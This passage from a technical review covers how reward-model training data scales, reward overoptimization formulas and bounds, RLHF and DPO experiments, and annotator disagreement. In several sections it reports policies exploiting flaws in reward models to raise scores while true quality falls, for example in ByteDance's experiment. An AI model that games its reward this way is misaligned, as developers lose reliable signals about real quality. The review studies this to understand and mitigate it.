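But even with style control, adding more forum pairs did not improve the results. Overconfidence can't be the reason, because α rescales the rewards for each test. The HelpSteer2 results are even stronger evidence against style as the explanation. The curve was flat there too, although style control hardly affected those labels, presumably because the annotators followed strict guidelines. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a trend remains unexplained. They suggest that the forum's preferences conflict with the test labels in other ways, and they had no measure of emotional tone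 or cultural differences.

### Preferences or test labels

The flat curves could mean that subjective preferences don't follow a scaling law, or that these tests are poor at detecting one.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of test affects whether more data appears to help. Wang and colleagues had a chat model write 256 answers to each question, used their reward model to pick one, and scored the picks on two benchmarks with an AI judge. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, the 72-billion-parameter reward model's picks kept improving up to 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is asked only for the best output from a human perspective, the picks were best after 0.6 million pairs. The benchmarks also use different questions, but the judge's preferences evidently contribute to the difference. The human labels also contain plain mistakes. In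 one Chatbot Arena example, the user preferred a faulty proof to a correct counterexample, though a few such cases don't show how common these mistakes are.

Accuracy on held-out StackExchange votes, meanwhile, kept rising with both data and model size. Since those votes are also human preferences, preferences can probably be learned at scale, which suggests that the difficulty is in using one group's preferences to predict another's judgements. Most StackExchange questions have answers that either work or don't, so votes on them may contain little information about tone, or about how much detail someone wants in a casual conversation. If so, another ten million votes would add little, and the accuracy curve for the other group's judgements would be nearly flat even if every test label were perfect. Disagreement between people would flatten it further.

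A better test would train on millions of votes about matters of taste and measure the loss on carefully labelled comparisons of the same kind. Wang and colleagues did not run this test, but they conclude that progress on subjective questions depends more on better annotation than on more forum data.

### Adding human or synthetic comparisons

The forum stage was more useful as preparation for further training. Wang and colleagues took models that had or had not gone through it and fine-tuned them on three datasets: about 7,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer2, about 100,000 AI-labelled ones from UltraFeedback, and about 800,000 from RLHFlow, a mixture of public datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 72-billion-parameter model with style control, without and then with the forum stage.

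| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Well-written but flawed answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

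The gains are largest with the fewest comparisons and mostly small with 800,000. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes improved in all three cases, although forum data alone had shown no trend there. The model had apparently learned something relevant to those judgements that its raw scores did not express. Safety results were mixed. (The paper gives its gains as relative percentages, so the rise in code accuracy from 60.8 to 69.3 appears as 14 percent.)

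With the forum stage, training on 7,000 comparisons gave better results on all eight objective tests than training on 100,000 without it. The two datasets differ in source as well as size, so this result can't be used to work out how many human labels the forum votes replace. A large collection was still useful, since a model trained on 800,000 comparisons without the forum stage predicted Chatbot Arena votes better than one trained on 7,000 with it.

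The reward models in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* also need human labels. They are pretrained without labels, then fine-tuned on 150,000 examples, each consisting of three answers ranked by annotators.

### Reactions in conversations with chatbots

Few chatbot conversations come with votes, but in many of them users complain about an answer in their next message. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such follow-up messages, drawn from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 17 percent criticized the previous answer, 1 percent were positive about it, and 82 percent showed no clear reaction.

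A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the messages into five grades, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues discarded the unclear middle grade and kept about 186,000 answers with grades from 1 to 4. The answers are not paired, so the Bradley-Terry model does not apply. The reward model estimates the probabilities that an answer's grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these rewards have a fixed scale, so a developer can compare answers to different prompts.

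Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for such cases and corrected 572 labels, only about 0.3 percent of the data. Without this correction, the accuracy of the smaller of their two reward models fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent on test pairs where refusing was right, and rose from 72.0 to 97.0 percent on pairs where the chatbot should have answered.

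Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 percent on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style, while the best of eight established reward models scored 62.8. On RewardBench it scored 86.0, against 95.1 for the best. It was also about two points behind the best at predicting Chatbot Arena votes, so learning from real users gave it no clear advantage in predicting other users' choices. Its base model, Qwen3, was newer than the others', so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the base model.

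In one experiment in the paper, Peng and colleagues built training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of data, and at any given amount the more diverse set produced the better model. A public chatbot can supply this diversity far more easily than a team of hired labellers.

It is less clear how far the labels reflect the users' own judgments. When a message is ambiguous, the instructions to gpt-oss-120b allow it to grade the answer on its own judgment. Peng and colleagues also reclassified 12,310 unclear reactions as positive because they came close to a satisfied message on the same topic, which enlarged the positive group by 29 percent. These figures imply that about a quarter of the graded answers were positive even before that addition, compared with only one in eighteen clear reactions in the original sample. Many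 of the positive grades probably reflect gpt-oss-120b's reading of the conversation or the answer more than anything a user clearly expressed.

A user reacting to an answer also has less information than someone making a considered comparison, because the user has seen only one answer and may be unable to tell that it is wrong. Complaints are overrepresented because users who get a good answer may close the window without replying.

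Peng and colleagues nevertheless found these rewards useful for training. They used them to pick the best and worst of eight new answers to each prompt, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs with DPO. The model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when the pairs were picked using ArmoRM, an established reward model.

### Pairs made from web pages

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) build comparisons from mathematical web text without using people's reactions. They cut the text into passages of 1,536 tokens and split each into an opening of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024. The opening serves as the prompt, its true continuation as the preferred answer, and the continuations of the other passages in the same training batch as rejected answers. A batch of 32 passages therefore gives 32 × 31 =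 992 comparisons, and the full 11 million tokens give about 220,000.

These labels record which text originally followed which. Nobody has judged the quality of the text, so the original ending of a muddled explanation counts as the preferred answer even if it is muddled too. A reward model can still learn from such pairs whether an answer fits its prompt, which is part of what makes an answer good.

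On RewardBench 2, where guessing scores about 25 percent, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 36.2. At its peak it scored 7.7 points higher overall than before training, and 16.1 points higher on the mathematics questions. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already been instruction-tuned did best, with 57.0. It scored 73.8 on the original RewardBench, well below the 85.2 that Liu and colleagues reached with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and carefully selected comparisons.

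The choice of rejected continuations mattered greatly. When Fan and colleagues cut passages only at the ends of sentences, the peak gain shrank from 7.7 points to 0.8. They explain that this method discards many passages, so a batch contains mostly unrelated texts and the true continuation is easy to spot. Cutting anywhere leaves more neighbouring passages from the same page in a batch, so the model has to distinguish the true continuation from similar ones. Web text offers an almost unlimited number of pairs, but most would be too easy to teach the model much.

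They also added a penalty on large scores. In best-of-N selection on school mathematics problems, accuracy with the penalty rose with N and then levelled off. Without it, overoptimization was severe. Accuracy peaked at a small N and eventually fell below that of picking an answer at random.

Fan and colleagues then used the 7-billion-parameter reward model for reinforcement learning. Training with it raised a 3-billion-parameter policy's score on the MATH benchmark from 26.8 to 42.0 percent, about the same as with one strong conventional reward model and slightly less than with another. In a control, the reward model started from the same language model but had no training on web text, and the policy still reached 39.9 percent. The web text thus accounts for about 2 of the 15 points gained, and it added 0.7 to 1.1 points in their three other comparisons with the control. Differences this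 small could easily change from one training run to the next. The experiment is also small for a study of scaling, since Wang and colleagues trained on nearly 3,000 times as many tokens.

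## How much a model improves when its reward model has more data

How much a policy improves depends on its reward model's data and on how strongly the developer optimizes against that model. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found formulas for the effect of optimization but none for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a formula for both in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. It implies that more comparisons always help, but that the gain grows very slowly.

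### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels had no noise. They held out a tenth of the comparisons and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

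The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then declined. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing from 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". Choosing from 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. That answer had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Choosing from 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. Results on single questions are erratic, and the trend is clear only in averages over many questions.

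Two formulas describe the average gold score:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly overoptimization then lowers it. Their values differ between best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and they are unrelated to the α and β in the earlier formulas. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more gently.

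Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. They then tested it up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N. The gain peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. A better reward model that halves β would double the peak to 2.5, but reaching it would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers per prompt. With 1,400 answers, the better reward model gives a gain of about 1.9, so a developer who improves the reward model without optimizing harder gets only part of the benefit.

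Random error in the proxy explains some of the shortfall in quality. If the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, choosing the highest score also favors answers whose errors raise their scores. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score. Such errors make the gain in quality smaller than the rise in the proxy score, but they can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

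KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-N, because reinforcement learning needs a far larger divergence to reach the same gain. A KL penalty did not help in this experiment. It made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would, but did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

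### More comparisons, but no clean law

When Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. But the coefficients α and β changed less regularly with data size than with the reward model's parameter count, so the results gave no formula for extrapolating to larger datasets.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had a loss close to that of guessing, and optimizing against them improved the gold score very little. Larger reward models did not need substantially fewer comparisons to get past this threshold. This last result contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the paper notes that it may be specific to this experiment.

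Gao and colleagues tested whether the reward models trained on small datasets did poorly because they had too few training steps. They trained some of them for four passes over 2,000 comparisons. The loss fell only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693, and the gold score did not change. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and raised the gold score substantially. Malik and colleagues later found that a second pass can improve a reward model. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Gao and colleagues ran their test only on datasets near the minimum size.

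Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If it is true, a developer could use a curve of reward model loss to predict policy gains.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the main results with open models. They also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers, this eliminated overoptimization and raised the final gold score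 by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The improvement added to the one from more data, so the gain doesn't depend only on the number of comparisons.

Developers can also collect comparisons in rounds, each using answers from the latest policy. If α and β stay the same across rounds, the reinforcement learning formula implies that splitting the same total distance d evenly over k rounds adds βd log k to the final gain. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues did not test this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but that each round helps less than the one before.

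### A bound that grows as the square root of a logarithm

Aouad and colleagues look at the best gain a policy can reach for a given number of comparisons, instead of at α and β separately. They claim that it grows roughly in proportion to:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is smaller than log M, the policy isn't making full use of the data. If K is larger than log M, the extra optimization doesn't improve true quality and may reduce it.

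They derive this from a simplified model. Imagine a large stock of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p. Labellers compare M pairs, chosen without regard to the rewards or to the prompt that will come up later. The starting policy picks suitable answers without any information about rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use all M labels. Its average gain over μ then satisfies:

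gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof has two halves, one for each term inside the minimum. The first uses a standard inequality from information theory, which holds for any quantity f:

average of f under the trained policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the starting policy)

Let f be t times the amount by which the reward exceeds μ, where t is any positive number. The starting policy's choices are unrelated to the rewards, so its reward is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives:

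gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, so we can choose the t that makes the right side smallest, √(2K)/σ, which gives a bound of σ√(2K).

The second half shows how the amount of data limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside the comparisons gains nothing on average. All the gain must come from compared answers that also suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these.

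Now suppose, generously, that the labels revealed the exact rewards of these answers. The policy could do no better than choose the best of them, or settle for an average answer if they were all below μ. Call the resulting gain Z. The average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2), because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. And e raised to the average of tZ is never more than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

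gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the smallest right side is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The growth is slow because very good answers are rare in the tail of a normal distribution, so each further improvement takes many more draws. The best of 10 random draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2.

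### What a hundred times more data buys

When p = 0.01 and there are 10,000 comparisons, 2pM is 200 and the data bound is σ√(2 log 201), or 3.26σ. With 1,000,000 comparisons, a hundred times as many, the bound is 4.45σ, which is 37 percent higher. Doubling the bound from 3.26σ would take about 82 billion comparisons.

The developer also has to optimize harder to use the extra data. The bound of 3.26σ requires 5.3 nats of KL divergence, or best-of-N with about 550 answers per prompt. The bound of 4.45σ requires 9.9 nats, or about 54,000 answers. With only 16 answers, the bound is 1.9σ for either dataset, though more data could still bring the actual gain closer to it.

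Under this bound, multiplying the number of comparisons by 100 multiplies the gain by 1.37 between 10,000 and a million comparisons, but only by 1.21 between a million and 100 million. If the gain followed a power law in M, the factor would be the same in both cases. Pretraining loss instead falls toward a floor, and a power law describes how it approaches that floor. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, 100 times more text removes 81 percent of the data term, whatever the starting amount.

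To show that a policy can come fairly close to the upper bound, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset. They choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking, and the policy picks the highest-ranked suitable answer. The gain is then about σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))), which is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound when M is very large. The gap is wider at realistic sizes. With p = 0.01 and a million comparisons, the formula gives 2.3σ, about half the upper bound. With noisy Bradley-Terry labels, the upper bound stays the same and the gain from this construction grows in the same way, but with a smaller constant.

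These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured p for a real dataset. The theory also makes the strong assumption that rewards are independent. A real reward model learns from one answer what makes another good, even if no labeller saw the second. The theory accounts for this only through p, which Aouad and colleagues treat as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. In their own experiment, none of the answers used for evaluation appeared in any training comparison, so the theory taken literally would predict no gain. The bound is therefore more useful as a guess about the shape of the curve than as a limit on what a reward model can achieve.

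### Testing the formula

The gold model in the experiment is a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had a 4-billion-parameter chat model write 600 answers to each, and divided each prompt's answers into 300 pairs. They trained proxies on as few as 600 comparisons (from two prompts) and as many as 300,000 (from all 1,000).

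They evaluated on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They measured the gold score of best-of-N for N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gain for each proxy. A developer without a gold model would have to find the best N in some other way, so these results are somewhat optimistic. They also tried tilting, which gives each sampled answer a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. This approximates what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce if it worked perfectly.

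The table gives the R² of three formulas fitted to the gain in some of the settings. In the noisy settings, about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | clean | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.537 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.527 |
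| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.511 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | clean | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.476 |

A gain proportional to M or √M fits badly. For the smallest proxy, the difference in fit between √log M and log M was not statistically significant in any setting, and log M fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √log M fit significantly better when the labels were clean.

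The counterpart of the formula used in pretraining is a curve with a ceiling, which Aouad and colleagues did not test. Suppose that each doubling of the comparisons closed 3.7 percent of the remaining gap to some maximum gain. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, this curve would be practically indistinguishable from √log M, so the experiment can't show whether the gain grows without limit or levels off.

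Improvement may reach a ceiling on some tasks. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely, the gold scores were not normally distributed, and extreme scores tended to be low rather than high. If a question has one right answer, the policy soon learns to give it, and more comparisons can then add little.

The results are more consistent with those of Gao and colleagues than they first appear. The height of the peak can change smoothly with data even if the fitted values of α and β are irregular, because errors in the two partly offset each other. However, the minimum of 2,000 comparisons looks less general. Two or three of the ten proxies used in each fit had about 2,000 comparisons or fewer, yet for the smallest proxy with clean labels, all ten results lie close to one smooth curve.

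The main gap in the evidence is that the experiment uses no human labels and no policy trained by reinforcement learning, both of which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work. Human labels may differ from what people want, and Gao and colleagues had already identified this as a source of overoptimization that an experiment with a gold model can't capture.

### What happens in reinforcement learning

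Experiments that do train policies have produced no comparable formula, but they also find quickly diminishing returns. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models and policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Training the reward model on more data helped, especially if the data covered more prompts. Hou and colleagues used about 11,000 mathematics questions and varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions per question (from 5 to 40). For the same total number of solutions, reward models trained on more questions picked better answers in best-of-N. Accuracy rose almost in a straight line as they added questions, though they tested only an eightfold range. The labels marked solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not carry over to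 matters of taste.

In their 2026 experiment, Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their curve shows the effect of adding prompts. Collecting 300,000 comparisons on 300,000 different prompts might produce a considerably larger gain than collecting the same number on 1,000 prompts, and adding more comparisons on the same few prompts might help very little.

As N grew, best-of-N selection with the reward model produced much better answers, but training the policy with the same number of samples per prompt improved it far less. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's average over five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 52.3 percent with 4 samples per prompt and to 53.0 with 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the averages were 53.5 and 53.6. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model did better, and quality dropped with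 16 samples. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the preference labels.

Such gaps may arise because accuracy measures only how a reward model ranks answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking. But Hou and colleagues divided each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, which should largely remove the problem, so their gap probably has another cause.

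Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for one with 200 billion. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but overoptimization set in at almost the same KL divergence. A team that moves to a larger policy may therefore gain less from the comparisons it already has.

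Adding prompts to policy training doesn't make up for a weak reward model. When Hou and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose throughout, but results on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly and then hardly changed.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw this at a larger scale at ByteDance. They added 5 million prompts to an existing million and got no improvement, and test scores declined after about 3,500 training steps. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer, and it rated the policy's answer higher on about 90 percent of the new prompts. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the reference and had exploited flaws in the reward model. They got better results than with the original million prompts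 alone when they kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts and trained on code and mathematics first.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied how strongly training kept the policy close to the starting model, and used GPT-4 to judge the resulting summaries against those in the dataset.

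As the policy moved further from the starting model, the share of its summaries that GPT-4 preferred rose and then fell. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. When the weight on staying close to the starting model was low, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of the data and got worse as they trained on the rest, though the same comparisons might have helped a policy held closer to the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues used one dataset throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how the peak would change with a larger one.

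The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fit these results well when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score. A quadratic curve in d, like the one for best-of-N, fit about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show which shape is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how few of the possible answers the comparisons cover. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. If the starting model gives these two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. Probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 percent therefore have the same loss as 1, 1 and 98 percent, even though the second policy almost always gives the answer that nobody has judged.

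The loss is therefore a poor guide to quality. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found that the quality of the summaries had little or no relation to the training loss or to how accurately the policy ranked labelled pairs. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A developer who uses these methods can't tell from the loss when to stop training, so they have to judge the policy's own answers along the way.

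## What a single comparison can and cannot tell

Adding comparisons brings small gains partly because each one carries little information. A label that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit, though an annotator may have read two answers of 300 tokens each to produce it. In pretraining, the same 600 tokens would give the model 600 prediction targets.

The 2,919,326 comparisons used for Llama 2 contain at most one bit each, or about 0.36 megabytes in total. Meta pretrained the same models on two trillion tokens. At a loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, the total loss over that text would be about 5.8 trillion bits, two million times the maximum for the comparisons.

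That ratio exaggerates the difference in what a model can learn. By the usual estimates of the floor on pretraining loss, most of those 2.9 bits are noise that no model could predict. A reward model also starts from a pretrained language model, which already represents many of the features that make an answer good. The labels mainly have to pick out the right features, and twenty bits are enough to pick one item out of a million. This may be why even a few thousand comparisons can be useful.

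A label carries a full bit of information only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. When a reward model already gives one answer an 88 percent chance of winning, the label carries about half a bit on average. As the reward model improves, more labels confirm what it already predicted.

Finer rating scales can record more information per comparison. Anthropic's annotators marked early comparisons on an eight-point scale, which can record up to three bits. But Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces such grades to a preferred and a rejected answer before training.

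### What noise does to a label

Annotators often disagree. Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73 percent for InstructGPT, the model from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability a, and that annotators err independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

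a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

a = (1 + √0.46) / 2 ≈ 0.84

Each annotator is therefore right about 84 percent of the time. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the information in a label is one bit minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing it:

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) ≈ 0.36 bits

An error rate of 16 percent thus destroys almost two thirds of the information. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of agreement.

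| Two annotators agree | Each is right | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 |
| 67% | 79% | 0.26 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Real pairs vary in difficulty, which changes the result. Suppose that 46 percent of pairs are so clear that everyone gets them right, and that annotators guess on the rest. They still agree 73 percent of the time, but each is now right only 73 percent of the time. A reward model that could recognize the clear pairs would get a full bit from each of them, or 0.46 bits per label on average. If it couldn't recognize them, it would get only 0.16 bits per label.

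Annotators' errors are not independent either. Annotators who share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer when in doubt, agree more often without being right more often, so the calculation overstates their accuracy. If they always chose the longer answer, they would agree every time, and their labels would show only which answer was longer.

The calculation also assumes that each pair has a right answer. If one person wants a short explanation and another wants a long one, neither has made a mistake.

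### Error or taste

Annotator errors and differences in users' taste need different remedies. If annotators err independently and each is right 84 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 93 percent of the time, though this requires three labels per pair. If 60 percent of users prefer the longer answer and 40 percent the shorter, a thousand labels will only measure that split more precisely.

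Training labellers carefully does not eliminate disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work throughout the project. The labellers came to agree with the researchers as often as the researchers agreed with each other, within the margin of error. But the researchers, who had defined the task, still disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the pairs.

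Annotators still disagree when they are selected more strictly. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, used native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99 percent on earlier jobs. Four of them judged each pair, and their agreement averaged 67 percent and varied by task type.

| | Who agrees with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
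| InstructGPT, general instructions | annotators with each other | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | labellers with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, news summaries | labellers with each other | 66.9% |
| *HREF*, eleven kinds of task | each annotator with the others | 59.5% to 74.3% |

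These rates come from different tasks, and *HREF* compares each annotator with the rest of the group instead of with one other person, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of annotator disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

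Such figures alone don't prove that people have different tastes. Even if every pair had one right answer and four annotators each found it 84 percent of the time, they would fail to agree unanimously on about half of all pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the likely causes. The columns add up to more than 100 percent because annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons.

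| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
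| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command prompt. The request was ambiguous, so the user could have wanted either.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error. The table makes this plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Almost any two answers differ in length, so finding a difference in length doesn't show that it caused the disagreement. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.58 or 0.59 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Asking the same people to judge the same pairs twice would be a more direct test. If they repeat their own choices but still disagree with each other, their tastes differ, whereas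 anyone who contradicts their own earlier choices is probably guessing.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Annotator disagreement, whatever its cause, limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If each test label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, a reward model does best by always predicting the more popular answer, but it will still be marked wrong whenever the annotator preferred the other one.

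The agreement rate determines roughly where this ceiling lies. Let q be the lead of the more popular answer in a pair, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity, so that a fraction (1 + q)/2 of annotators choose it. Then:

agreement between two annotators = (1 + average of q²) / 2

best possible accuracy = (1 + average of q) / 2

With 73 percent agreement, the average of q² is 0.46. The average of q can't be smaller than this, because q never exceeds 1, and it can't be larger than √0.46, or 0.68, so the best possible accuracy is between 73 and 84 percent. It is 84 percent if annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, and 73 percent if they are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

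A reward model can therefore predict people's choices better than another person could. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model agreed with labellers on news summaries about as often as the labellers agreed with each other, but it may still have had room to improve, because the highest accuracy possible on that task could be anywhere from 67 to 79 percent.

Label errors also limit how low the loss can go. If labels are right 84 percent of the time on every pair, even a perfect reward model has a loss of 0.44 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so more data can reduce the loss by at most 0.25 nats from the guessing level.

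On real data, reward models' accuracies do seem to cluster below some limit. Zhang and colleagues tested several models against every annotator's labels. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref was 66 percent accurate on held-out MultiPref pairs. Two strong public models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, trained on other data, scored 65 and 64 percent. The difference in training data may have lowered their scores, but their larger size brought little apparent benefit.

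Dataset builders can raise the ceiling by removing near-ties or pairs that annotators disagree on. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with strong disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to obtain the individual labels to study those examples.

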